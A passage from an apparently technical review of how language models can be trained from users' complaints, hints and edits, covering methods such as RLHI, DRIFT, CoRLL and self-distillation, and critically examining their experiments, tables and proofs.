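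A second method in the same paper, which used no complaints about individual responses, supports this reading. Llama wrote 64 responses to each request, and the reward model, given the user's profile, picked the best and the worst as a pair. The Llama model trained on these pairs reached 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2, more than twice the score of the model trained on rewrites, although it also had the advantage of generating new pairs during training.

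The feedback still adds 5.7 points overall in the evaluation closest to real use. When the user's profile is also in the prompt at test time, the advantage in fitting the user's preferences grows to 7.9 points. The previous tests of LLM judges suggest that the judge may also have missed some repairs. In a human study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the baseline.

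The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on the winners alone, and DPO did better in both evaluations. They attribute this to the losers, which give the policy something to move away from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests a further reason. In its experiments, fine-tuning helped only when a stronger model had written the winners, whereas preference training could also work with weaker winners if they were sufficiently better than the losers. Llama wrote its own winners here, so fine-tuning on them could do little to improve it.

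### The reasoning test

The same paper tests messages like "step 3 has an error". The researchers knew of no public collection of real users discussing hard mathematics, so they simulated one from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to competition problems in which people have marked each step as right or wrong. They drew 10,000 solutions with errors. The simulated user pointed out the first wrong step, in words such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the fix. Llama then rewrote each solution, and the researchers trained Llama with the rewrites as winning samples and the dataset's solutions as losing samples.

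They tested the result on four benchmarks, averaging over 50 attempts at each problem:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (mathematics and science) | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| Average | 26.5% | 31.8% |

Training on feedback that never contains an answer produced a gain of 5.3 points, but the paper describes no check of the rewritten solutions against the problems' known answers. Llama solved fewer than one olympiad problem in five before training, so many of its rewrites were probably still wrong. The simulated user also sometimes said that the losing solution's final answer was correct despite the faulty step. If the rewrite then changed that answer, the pair taught the policy to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

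The paper compares the trained model only with the original Llama, so the source of the gain is unclear. There is no version in which Llama solved the problems from scratch, as there was for WildChat, and none in which the user said only that the solution was wrong. Without these, we can't tell whether naming the step helped. The paper also doesn't compare the method with fine-tuning on correct solutions or rewarding each correct final answer, which a developer with known answers would normally try first.

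The losing samples also came from a different model, so Llama could reduce the loss partly by moving away from that model's style, whether or not the mathematics was wrong. The largest gain was on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where Llama started close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on mathematics may have improved reasoning in general, but a change in how the model lays out its work or states its final choice could also raise that score.

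The test therefore shows that training on unverified rewrites can improve a small model, at least when people have confirmed that the losing samples contain errors. It doesn't show that the policy learned from the hint. Training on the same 10,000 problems with rewrites from scratch would be an easy way to check.

### DRIFT: real complaints as fixed losers

RLHI replaces the responses that users complained about, whereas DRIFT, by Wang and colleagues, keeps them as losing samples throughout training. In each round, the current policy reads the conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve, and writes a new winning sample. No reward model or stronger model checks it. The policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the complaints came from the WildFeedback labels described earlier.

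Training began with a warm start on 491 pairs in which a user had complained about a response and then been satisfied with its revision. These are the only pairs in DRIFT's own training whose winner a user had approved. Two rounds of DPO followed, using either about 4,000 or 11,000 complaints.

Wang's group compared DRIFT with two methods that also build new pairs in each round. SPIN uses responses that satisfied the user as fixed winners and the policy's own new responses as losers. Iterative DPO, in the form they tested, has the policy write the winner after reading the complaint and the loser without reading it. The table gives the scores after the second round.

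| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2 wins, 7B | AlpacaEval 2 wins, 14B | Length-controlled wins, 7B | Length-controlled wins, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Warm start only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO, 4,000 complaints | 48.9 | 56.6 | 41.2 | 48.3 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
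| Iterative DPO, 11,000 complaints | 46.2 | 51.4 | 35.8 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT, 4,000 complaints | 51.1 | 57.6 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| DRIFT, 11,000 complaints | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

DRIFT has the best WildBench scores at both sizes, about 3 points above the untrained models. It does less well on AlpacaEval 2, where the 14B model trained by iterative DPO on 4,000 complaints beats both DRIFT models. When that benchmark corrects for length, most of the DRIFT 7B model's gain comes from the warm start, and the DRIFT 14B model scores slightly below its warm start. On WildBench, DRIFT's 7B model wrote responses about 10% longer than the untrained model's.

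The comparison with iterative DPO is useful because the two methods produce winners in the same way and differ only in the loser. A response that a real user criticised has a known fault. Iterative DPO instead uses a new response from the policy as the loser. That response may not have the fault, and then the ranking of two similar responses is more or less arbitrary. Iterative DPO with 11,000 such pairs made both models worse than they were at the start.

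Wang and colleagues explain their results by how much the winning and losing responses differ. When both come from the policy, they grow more alike as it improves, so the two gradients in the DPO bracket nearly cancel and give training little direction. Using a fixed bad response as the loser keeps the two responses different. They prove that the average size of the gradient stays above a positive bound, as long as some share of the pairs still has a noticeable weight and the gradients of winner and loser still differ.

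A large gradient can point the wrong way, so they also give conditions under which a small training step improves the true quality of the responses. One condition is that, in some share of the pairs, the winner is better than the loser by a fixed margin and learning from the pair improves quality on average. The proof assumes this, but a developer who doesn't check the rewrites needs to know whether it is true. The proof also leaves out any harm from the remaining pairs, where the winner may be worse.

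SPIN's 7B model may have lost nearly 11 points because its winners were old ChatGPT responses, many of them probably weaker than what Qwen2.5 writes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with fixed winners and freshly generated losers is little more than fine-tuning on the winners, so the policy would have learned to imitate worse responses. Shrinking contrast doesn't explain this drop either, because a vanishing gradient would make a policy stop improving, not get worse.

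It is also unclear how much the real complaints matter. Wang's group repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several models that GPT-4 scored, with no user complaints. With the low-scoring responses as losers, DRIFT reached 50.3 for the 7B model and 59.3 for the 14B model on WildBench, close to its results with real complaints. In both experiments, other models had written the losers and Qwen had written the winners, so the policy may have gained mainly by moving away from weaker models' responses. A run with randomly chosen ChatGPT responses as losers would separate this effect from that of the complaints.

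### Choosing the rewriter, the filters and the number of rounds

The case for a strong rewriting model is that winners seem to matter more than losers. Pan's group held the winners fixed and varied the quality of the losers, which changed the results little. Better winners with the same losers consistently gave a better policy. Their theory gives the policy that minimises the DPO loss, if winners and losers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

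$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and losing samples drawn from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$. On its first try, the trained policy would then answer the way the rewriting model does after a complaint, and no better. The winning and losing samples aren't really independent, because a rewrite depends on the response it corrects, but this limit is still reasonable to expect.

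DRIFT beat iterative DPO even though only the losers differed, which seems to contradict this finding. Both results can hold if losers matter mainly when they are too close in quality to the winners. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that across 21 datasets, results improved as the average quality gap grew, but only until the gap reached about 0.55 on its scale. A developer needs a clear difference between winner and loser, but once that exists, further effort is better spent on the winner.

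The policy is the cheapest model to use for rewriting, and its winning samples are already in its own style, so training on them changes less besides the fault. It should rewrite every response whose fault it can repair. A stronger model, instructed to change as little as possible, can rewrite the rest. Users sometimes supply the winning sample themselves by editing the text, which the next section covers.

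The filter should first test whether the rewrite fixes the fault that the user named. Where the correct answer is known, as in the coat problem, the developer can compare the rewrite with it directly. Elsewhere, an LLM judge with the complaint in its prompt can check the rewrite. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their judge summarise what the user wanted, compare the two versions and look for anything that had got worse before deciding. A general preference score is risky as the main filter because judges overlook some repairs. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real responses, keeping only the judge's choices would have lost two thirds of the pairs in which the feedback had made the difference. Comparing a rewrite with the original response, as RLHI does, may be easier for a judge, but nobody has measured how many good pairs that step removes.

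After the first test, a quality score is still useful for removing bad winners. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) discards pairs with low-quality winners during training, on the grounds that DPO is more sensitive to winners than to losers. RLHI's filtering results also show that leaving rewrites unfiltered can lose most of the benefit. Applying the same filter to a baseline of rewrites from scratch shows how much of the gain comes from the filter alone.

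A rewriting model can also revise one response several times. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows up to five rounds, tells the model only that its solution contains errors, and keeps the result if it scores higher than the original. Fewer rounds should be enough when the feedback identifies the error, since most of the improvement in the earlier tests came within two to four attempts.

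There is less evidence for repeating the training itself. With 11,000 complaints, DRIFT's second round raised the WildBench scores by about 1 point. With 4,000, it left the 7B model's score unchanged and lowered the 14B model's by 0.8 points. Each round also makes the old losers less likely, so their weight in the loss shrinks even though they still differ from the winners. A reasonable plan is to train for one round, test on held-out questions, and run a second round only if the first one helped. After that, the developer needs complaints about what the new policy writes.

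## Learning from the user's own edits

In RLHI and DRIFT, a model reads the user's complaint and writes the winning sample, but when users correct the draft by hand, they write the winning sample themselves. People edit for their own purposes, such as sending an email or finishing a report, and they stop when the text is good enough to use. The edited text is therefore usually better than the draft, but it may still be far from the best possible answer.

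*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people edit in short, targeted bursts, while language models make larger changes, even when the prompt specifies how much to change. Most experiments on learning from edits use a language model to play the user, so the simulated edits are probably larger than those real users make.

### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) formalized this situation in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round $t$, the system receives a context $x_t$ and presents a response $y_t$, and the user returns an improved version $\bar y_t$. The system never observes the utility $U$ that the user assigns to responses, and learns only that $\bar y_t$ is supposed to be better than $y_t$.

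The theory compares each improvement with the largest one possible. If $y_t^*$ is the best response, the assumption is

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\big]-\xi_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and the slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ allows for edits that fall short. Suppose a draft is worth 60 to the user and the best email 100. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no slack, the edited email must be worth at least 70. An edit that makes the email worse, worth only 55, needs a slack of 15.

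Regret is the average amount by which the drafts fall short of the best responses:

$$\text{REG}_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\big].$$

The simplest algorithm describes each response by a vector of features $\phi$, scores it with weights $w$, and presents the response with the highest score. After each edit, it adds $\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t)$ to the weights. If the user's utility is also a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w_*$, and no feature vector is longer than $R$, then

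$$\text{REG}_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}.$$

The proof first bounds the length of the weight vector $w$. The draft always has the highest score under the current weights, so an update never has a positive dot product with them, and after $T$ rounds their length is at most $2R\sqrt T$. Each edit also raises $w \cdot w_*$ by exactly the utility the user gained. That product can't exceed the lengths of $w$ and $w_*$ multiplied together, so the total gain is at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt T$. Dividing this bound by $\alpha$ gives a bound on the total regret.

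Weak edits only slow learning. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the second term, but four times as many rounds bring it back to its original value. Bad edits limit how far learning can go. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and an average slack of 2, the first term stays at 8 however long training lasts.

The guarantee is also limited when users stop editing early. Suppose they leave alone any draft within 10 points of the best. The gain in those rounds is zero, so the slack has to be $\alpha$ times the remaining gap. Dividing the slack by $\alpha$ gives the gap again, so the bound guarantees only that drafts will be good enough for users to leave alone.

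To check that real behaviour yields improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students searching with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top and treated the new ranking as the user's edit. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the ranking hadn't changed.

### CoRLL

A language model's scores are not weighted sums of fixed features, so the 2012 bound doesn't cover it. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, proved a more general one. Its second term is the accumulated loss of whatever method learns from the pairs, divided by $\alpha T$, so a developer can use any good preference learner. Their algorithm, CoRLL, uses DPO:

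1. Sample $k$ responses from the current policy and show the user the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model.
2. Store the user's edited version as the winning sample and the draft as the losing sample.
3. After about 64 pairs, take one DPO step and continue with the updated policy.

Tucker's group tested it on film reviews with a 124-million-parameter model, on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on general assistance with a 13-billion-parameter model. To simulate the user, they used an "expert" model already trained on each benchmark's preference data. In one version, the expert wrote several responses and returned one that was slightly better than the draft. In another, it rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens. The policy improved in both versions. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the two larger models after training to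 the same models before it.

| Feedback during training | Summaries | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Edits only just better than the draft | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| The same, but including edits worse than the draft | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Correct rankings of two responses by the policy | 56.0% | 54.4% |

In the second row, bad edits became more common as the drafts improved, and by the end they made up more than 35% of the pairs for summaries and more than 45% for assistance. The method tolerated these errors well, but they were mild. When none of the expert's responses beat the draft, the expert still returned its best one, so many of the mislabelled pairs were probably near-ties, and the response marked as better still came from a stronger model. A user who replaces a correct price with a wrong one does more damage than these edits did.

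Much of the lead over ranking also comes from the expert, because its edits add text that the policy might never have written. A ranking only compares the policy's own attempts. A competent human editor has the same advantage as the expert, but these experiments used no human edits.

On the film reviews, CoRLL learned at every level of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, and faster at higher levels. Choosing the draft from three samples worked better than generating only one, and using nine samples helped little more.

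### One edit read three ways

Suppose Tom, who works in a shop, asks a model for an email telling Maya that her coat is ready. These are the draft and his edited version:

> Dear Maya, I hope you are well. Your coat is ready to collect. Best regards, Tom

> Hi Maya, Your coat is ready to collect until 6. Thanks, Tom

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that such an edit contains three training signals at once.

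| Reading | Training signal from Tom's edit | Most reliable when |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | Raise the log-probability of the edited email, given the request | Users usually finish the job, so the edited text is close to ideal |
| Preference pair | The edited email wins and the draft loses, under the DPO loss | Users improve the text only partly, and the logged pairs cover the responses the policy might move towards |
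| Cost | The draft has a cost of 9 changed words, or 0.56 per word | The cost is easy to predict from the response, and the logs already include good responses |

The edit cost is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited text. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses it to measure a user's effort. Here, counting by words, changing "Dear" to "Hi" takes 1 edit, deleting the sentence about Maya's health takes 5, and changing "Best regards" to "until 6 Thanks" takes 3. The total is 9, for a draft of 16 words.

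Imitation and the preference pair both make the new greeting and "until 6" more likely. The edit cost doesn't teach the model any particular words, and it measures how much the user typed rather than how much each change matters. "Until 6" is the only new fact in the email, but it adds just 1 to the edit cost, which would be 8 without it.

The theory behind the table's last column assumes that a user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best response in a single edit. The best response is, roughly, the one that users would edit least. The theory also assumes that users are more likely to edit a worse response into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to the two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy. Misra and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, one round of edits shrinks the distance between the model's distribution of responses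 and the optimal one to at most $1-\gamma$ times its original size.

A policy that imitates the edits can therefore stay that far from the optimum, however much data it gets. At most a tenth of the original distance remains if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but up to nine tenths may remain if it is 0.1. The bound for DPO has no such remainder, though DPO needs more data when the logged pairs cover the possible responses poorly. A developer can use the cost by training a model to predict it and then applying reinforcement learning to lower the prediction. The amount of data needed for this depends on how complicated the cost is and how rarely the original model produces good responses.

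Misra's group combined the readings in two ways. Early ensembling trains one policy on the DPO loss plus a weighted imitation loss. Late ensembling trains several policies and scores each one by its average edit cost so far, minus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. It uses the policy with the lowest score for each new request, so it can adapt to new users without further training.

They tested these methods on Gao and colleagues' email and summary tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen 3 32B edited them. A "strong" simulated user applied every preference on a hidden list, such as "brief" or "bullet points", while a "weak" one applied only some of them. The test user was always strong. The table shows how much editing each response needed per word, so lower is better.

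| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when the training edits were partial, and DPO then did better. The theory doesn't explain why DPO on the strong user's summaries was worse than no training. One likely reason is that the DPO policies tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, and a user has to delete all the repeated text. The researchers trimmed long repetitions from every method's output, but this may not have fully fixed the problem.

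The paper favours late ensembling because it has the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, at 0.159. But early ensembling's is 0.161, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and early ensembling did better in three of the four columns. The main trends held when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the test user. The experiments did not test reinforcement learning that treats edits as a cost, because the cautious cost model in the theory is impractical to compute.

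Some evidence comes from real editors. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on paragraphs edited by expert writers, drawn from a collection of 1,282. They used both the before-and-after pairs and quality scores for each version. The best reward model chose the better text in 74% of comparisons on a writing benchmark where leading language models barely beat chance. However, the writers were polishing text for a study rather than for their own use.

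### Edits that add facts the model didn't have

Tom knows the shop closes at 6, but his request didn't mention it. A model trained to imitate his email learns to make up closing times.

Users often make edits that the model's input doesn't support. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 notes that an AI product drafted from medical visits and clinicians then edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one such edit. Their labelling model flagged 57% of the notes, and a reviewer confirmed 80% of a sample of 20. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be roughly 36% to 56%, before counting any cases the labelling model missed.

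The training experiment used simulated edits because the real ones are confidential. GPT-5.5 edited drafts of hospital summaries to match what the patients' clinicians had written. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on these edits raised its overlap with the clinicians' medical terms from 0.25 to 0.38 but lowered its accuracy score from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Two other small models also became less accurate.

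The remedy was to undo only the unsupported changes and keep the rest of each edit. For Tom's email, that means removing "until 6" and keeping "Hi". Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained models' summaries better grounded than those of models trained on raw edits. Models trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained models in nine cases. When many users add the same kind of fact, a developer can also put it in the model's context, so that those edits become supported.

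### Edits that reflect one person's style

Tom's "Hi" and "Thanks" may be personal preferences that wouldn't suit other users. Jeong used a model to label edits as either personal or suitable for clinicians in general. The labels matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Removing the edits labelled personal also reduced the improvement for two of the three models, so a shared model shouldn't depend on this filter.

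Storing style separately for each user is safer. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that drafts outreach emails, learns from edits to style and format and ignores changes to content such as dates. Gao and colleagues' method has a model describe in words the preference behind each edit, then adds the descriptions from similar past requests to the prompt, without changing the weights. With GPT-4 playing the user, this reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. When one description was used for every kind of document, summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all, because even one user wants different styles for different purposes.

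### Trivial edits and unread drafts

Gao and colleagues treat an edit below a set size as approval of the draft. This works for a moved comma, but changing £75 to £72 is just as small. A filter should therefore ignore spacing and punctuation, and keep any edit that changes a number or a name, or that adds or removes a "not".

An untouched draft is harder to interpret than an edited one. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) generalised coactive learning so that a robot can learn from several kinds of correction. They assume that a teacher who makes no correction found the action good enough, so they apply no loss. But people often accept text that isn't good enough. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary-care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical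 information service, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, adds that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

The three readings differ in how much harm this does. As a preference pair, an unedited draft has no effect, because the winner and the loser are identical and their gradients cancel. Imitation treats the draft as if the user had written it, and the cost reading gives it a cost of zero, the best possible score. A developer who uses either of the last two should leave out unedited drafts unless there is evidence that the user read them.

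Careful reviewers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition, but warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. A model trained on users' edits will therefore learn less about its omissions than about its other mistakes.

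### Edits that introduce errors

A user's edit can fix one part of a text and leave it inconsistent, for example by correcting the tax on a coat but not the total. A preference pair records only that the edited text is better than the original, whereas training the model to imitate the edited text also trains it to reproduce the inconsistency.

Other edits replace correct text with errors, which also reverses the preference pair. Developers can compare changed facts with the source document, recalculate changed figures, and have someone check any edit that conflicts with what other users have written before using it for training.

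## Using the hint to teach the model token by token

Training on a preference pair requires a second text, either a model's rewrite or a user's edit. A developer can also train without one by having the model reassess its original response. The model processes the £75 answer again with "step 3 has an error" in its context, and the trainer compares each token's probability with and without the message. Training then shifts each token's probability in the same direction the message did.

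Hübotter's group developed this approach and named it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) because the model acts as its own teacher. In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to users' follow-up messages.

### The advantage of each token

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the response, $y$ the response and $o$ the user's follow-up message. The hindsight policy is the same model with $o$ added to its prompt, written $\pi(\cdot \mid x, o)$. In the template that Kleine Buening's group used, the prompt presents $o$ as a future user message and instructs the model to let it guide the answer. The trainer then feeds in the original response, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. Each token $y_i$ gets an advantage:

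$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The update moves the parameters in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, with the advantages held constant. This is a policy gradient like the one in ReSpect, except that each token has its own reward.

The same update is also a distillation step, which trains one distribution to match another. At each position, the reverse KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the hindsight policy:

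$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi(v \mid o)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and the notation leaves out $x$ and the earlier tokens. The hindsight policy is a fixed target during the step. Differentiating gives two sums. One is $\sum_v \nabla \pi_\theta(v)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the other is

$$-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,A(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v).$$

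This is the average of $-A\,\nabla\log\pi$ over tokens drawn from the policy. So a policy-gradient step on one sampled token equals, in expectation, a step that reduces the divergence.

### A worked example

In an example from the SDPO paper, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model responds "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented. They are for the token right after "YES", with all tokens not listed grouped into one option. The last three columns show how an update changes each option's score, which is converted into a probability.

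| Next token | Without the message | With the message | Advantage | Change if the comma was sampled | Change if the end was sampled | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.6 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −0.99 | −0.66 | −0.75 |
| End of response | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.10 | +0.75 | +0.77 | +0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.69 | +0.25 | −0.11 | +0.05 |

The comma's advantage is $\log(0.05/0.6) = -2.48$. The token that ends the response would have had an advantage of $\log(0.9/0.3) = +1.10$, but the model never sampled it, so the update doesn't use that value. Its probability still rises, because penalizing the comma moves probability to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had.

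That worked here only because ending the response was already the most likely alternative. In the coat problem, suppose the model assigns the right figure, £12, a probability of 0.1 after "20% of £60 is". With "step 3 has an error" in the prompt, it multiplies correctly and the probability rises to 0.9.

| Next figure | Without the hint | With the hint | Change from the sampled token alone | Change from the full distribution |
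|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.99 | −0.41 |
| £12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Any other | 0.3 | 0.05 | +0.75 | +0.01 |

Penalising £15 alone raises the score of the other wrong figures three times as much as the score of £12. The full-distribution version computes the whole sum over $v$ instead of sampling one token, and nearly all of the increase goes to £12. The user never supplied that figure. The model calculated it once the hint was in its context, and the full distribution carries it into the weights. Over many samples the two versions agree on average, but a conversation log contains only one response to each message.

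The full version takes more memory, because the trainer compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position. A common compromise is to compare only the few most likely tokens.

Both versions treat each position separately with the earlier tokens fixed, so they don't account for how a different choice early on would have changed the rest of the response. The hindsight policy's input also includes only the part of the response before the token it is scoring. At step 3, that input doesn't yet include the wrong £15, and the policy has to produce the right figure in a single prediction, with no room for working. That is easy for 20% of £60 but may not be for a step in a long proof.

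### Training on 14,000 real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, the part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. They dropped conversations with no follow-up message, which left about 14,000 conversations and roughly 50,000 responses that had a follow-up. They used every follow-up, with no labels, rewrites or reward model, and trained on sampled tokens rather than the full distribution. The IFEval column in the table measures whether responses obey explicit format instructions.

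| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
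| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat logs | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the changes are small. The one large gain was 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Qwen3-4B, the model on which the researchers tuned the learning rate. The same model lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models use the follow-up message less reliably, which fits the loss but not the large gain.

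The last row shows the results without selecting logs for feedback. Qwen3-8B kept about half of its gains on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. Training on unselected logs therefore did little harm, but selecting for feedback was worth the effort.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those responses doesn't explain the models' improvement. It is less certain that the improvement came from what the users said, because adding any message to the prompt, along with an instruction to use it, can shift a model's style. A run with the follow-up messages shuffled between conversations would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

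The link to distillation is also weaker for the logs, because other models wrote the responses. The method matches distillation in expectation only when the tokens come from the policy being trained. The paper calls its estimate unbiased for logged conversations too, but that requires drawing a fresh token from the policy at each position, since scoring the logged token gives a different average update.

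### Unrelated messages and changing preferences

A message that has nothing to do with the response should leave the token probabilities almost unchanged, so the method should ignore it without a separate filter. In one of the paper's examples, the model drafted a friendly email. The follow-up "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone" gave words such as "Hey" and "Quick" large negative advantages, while the unrelated question "What is 27*4?" gave advantages close to zero throughout. Some unrelated messages produced slightly positive advantages, especially on tokens the model had been unsure about, so a change of subject can slightly reinforce the response. These are illustrative cases, and the paper doesn't measure how often the method reacts wrongly to an unrelated message.

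The group also tested the method on preferences, using a simulated user who wanted short, casual and simple text and commented on each summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. A judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model when the original had the user's preferences in its prompt. When the researchers switched the user's preference to detailed and professional text after 250 interactions, the model soon changed its style to match.

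In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. It kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones. In each experiment, however, the model that played the user also judged the results and was told to ignore factual correctness, so the tests show that style adapted quickly but not whether accuracy suffered. The method also can't distinguish an honest message from a manipulative one.

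### The reward interpretation

Kleine Buening's group offer a theoretical reason why the update should serve users. They suppose that each user has an unobserved reward $r$ and chooses a reply with probability

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\,\exp r(x, y, o)}{Z(x, y)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also suppose that the hindsight policy behaves like a Bayesian posterior, $\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x, y)$. The advantage of a whole response is then

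$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)} = r(x, y, o) - \log Z(x, y).$$

Averaged over the user's possible replies, this is the user's reward for the response minus a normalising term.

The researchers describe both assumptions as idealised, and the Bayesian one conflicts with the worked example. A user is much more likely to say "I said YES or NO only" after "YES, water is wet." than after "YES", so a true posterior would make the wordy response more likely given the complaint. The method works because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance for a new answer and the model follows it. The derivation is better read as an intuition than as a guarantee that training raises users' satisfaction.

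### OpenClaw-RL: verdicts and hints in one loss

Many follow-up messages, such as "Thanks, looks good", contain a verdict on the response but no hint about how to write it. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train on verdicts and hints together. Their system is built around OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers.

A judge model uses each response and the message that follows it to score the response +1, −1 or 0, and to determine whether the message contains information that could have improved the response. If it does, the judge writes three candidate hints of one to three sentences each. The hindsight policy receives one of these hints instead of the user's raw message. The loss for each token adds, with equal weight, a policy-gradient term based on the score and a distillation term based on the hint. When there is no hint, the loss has only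 the policy-gradient term.

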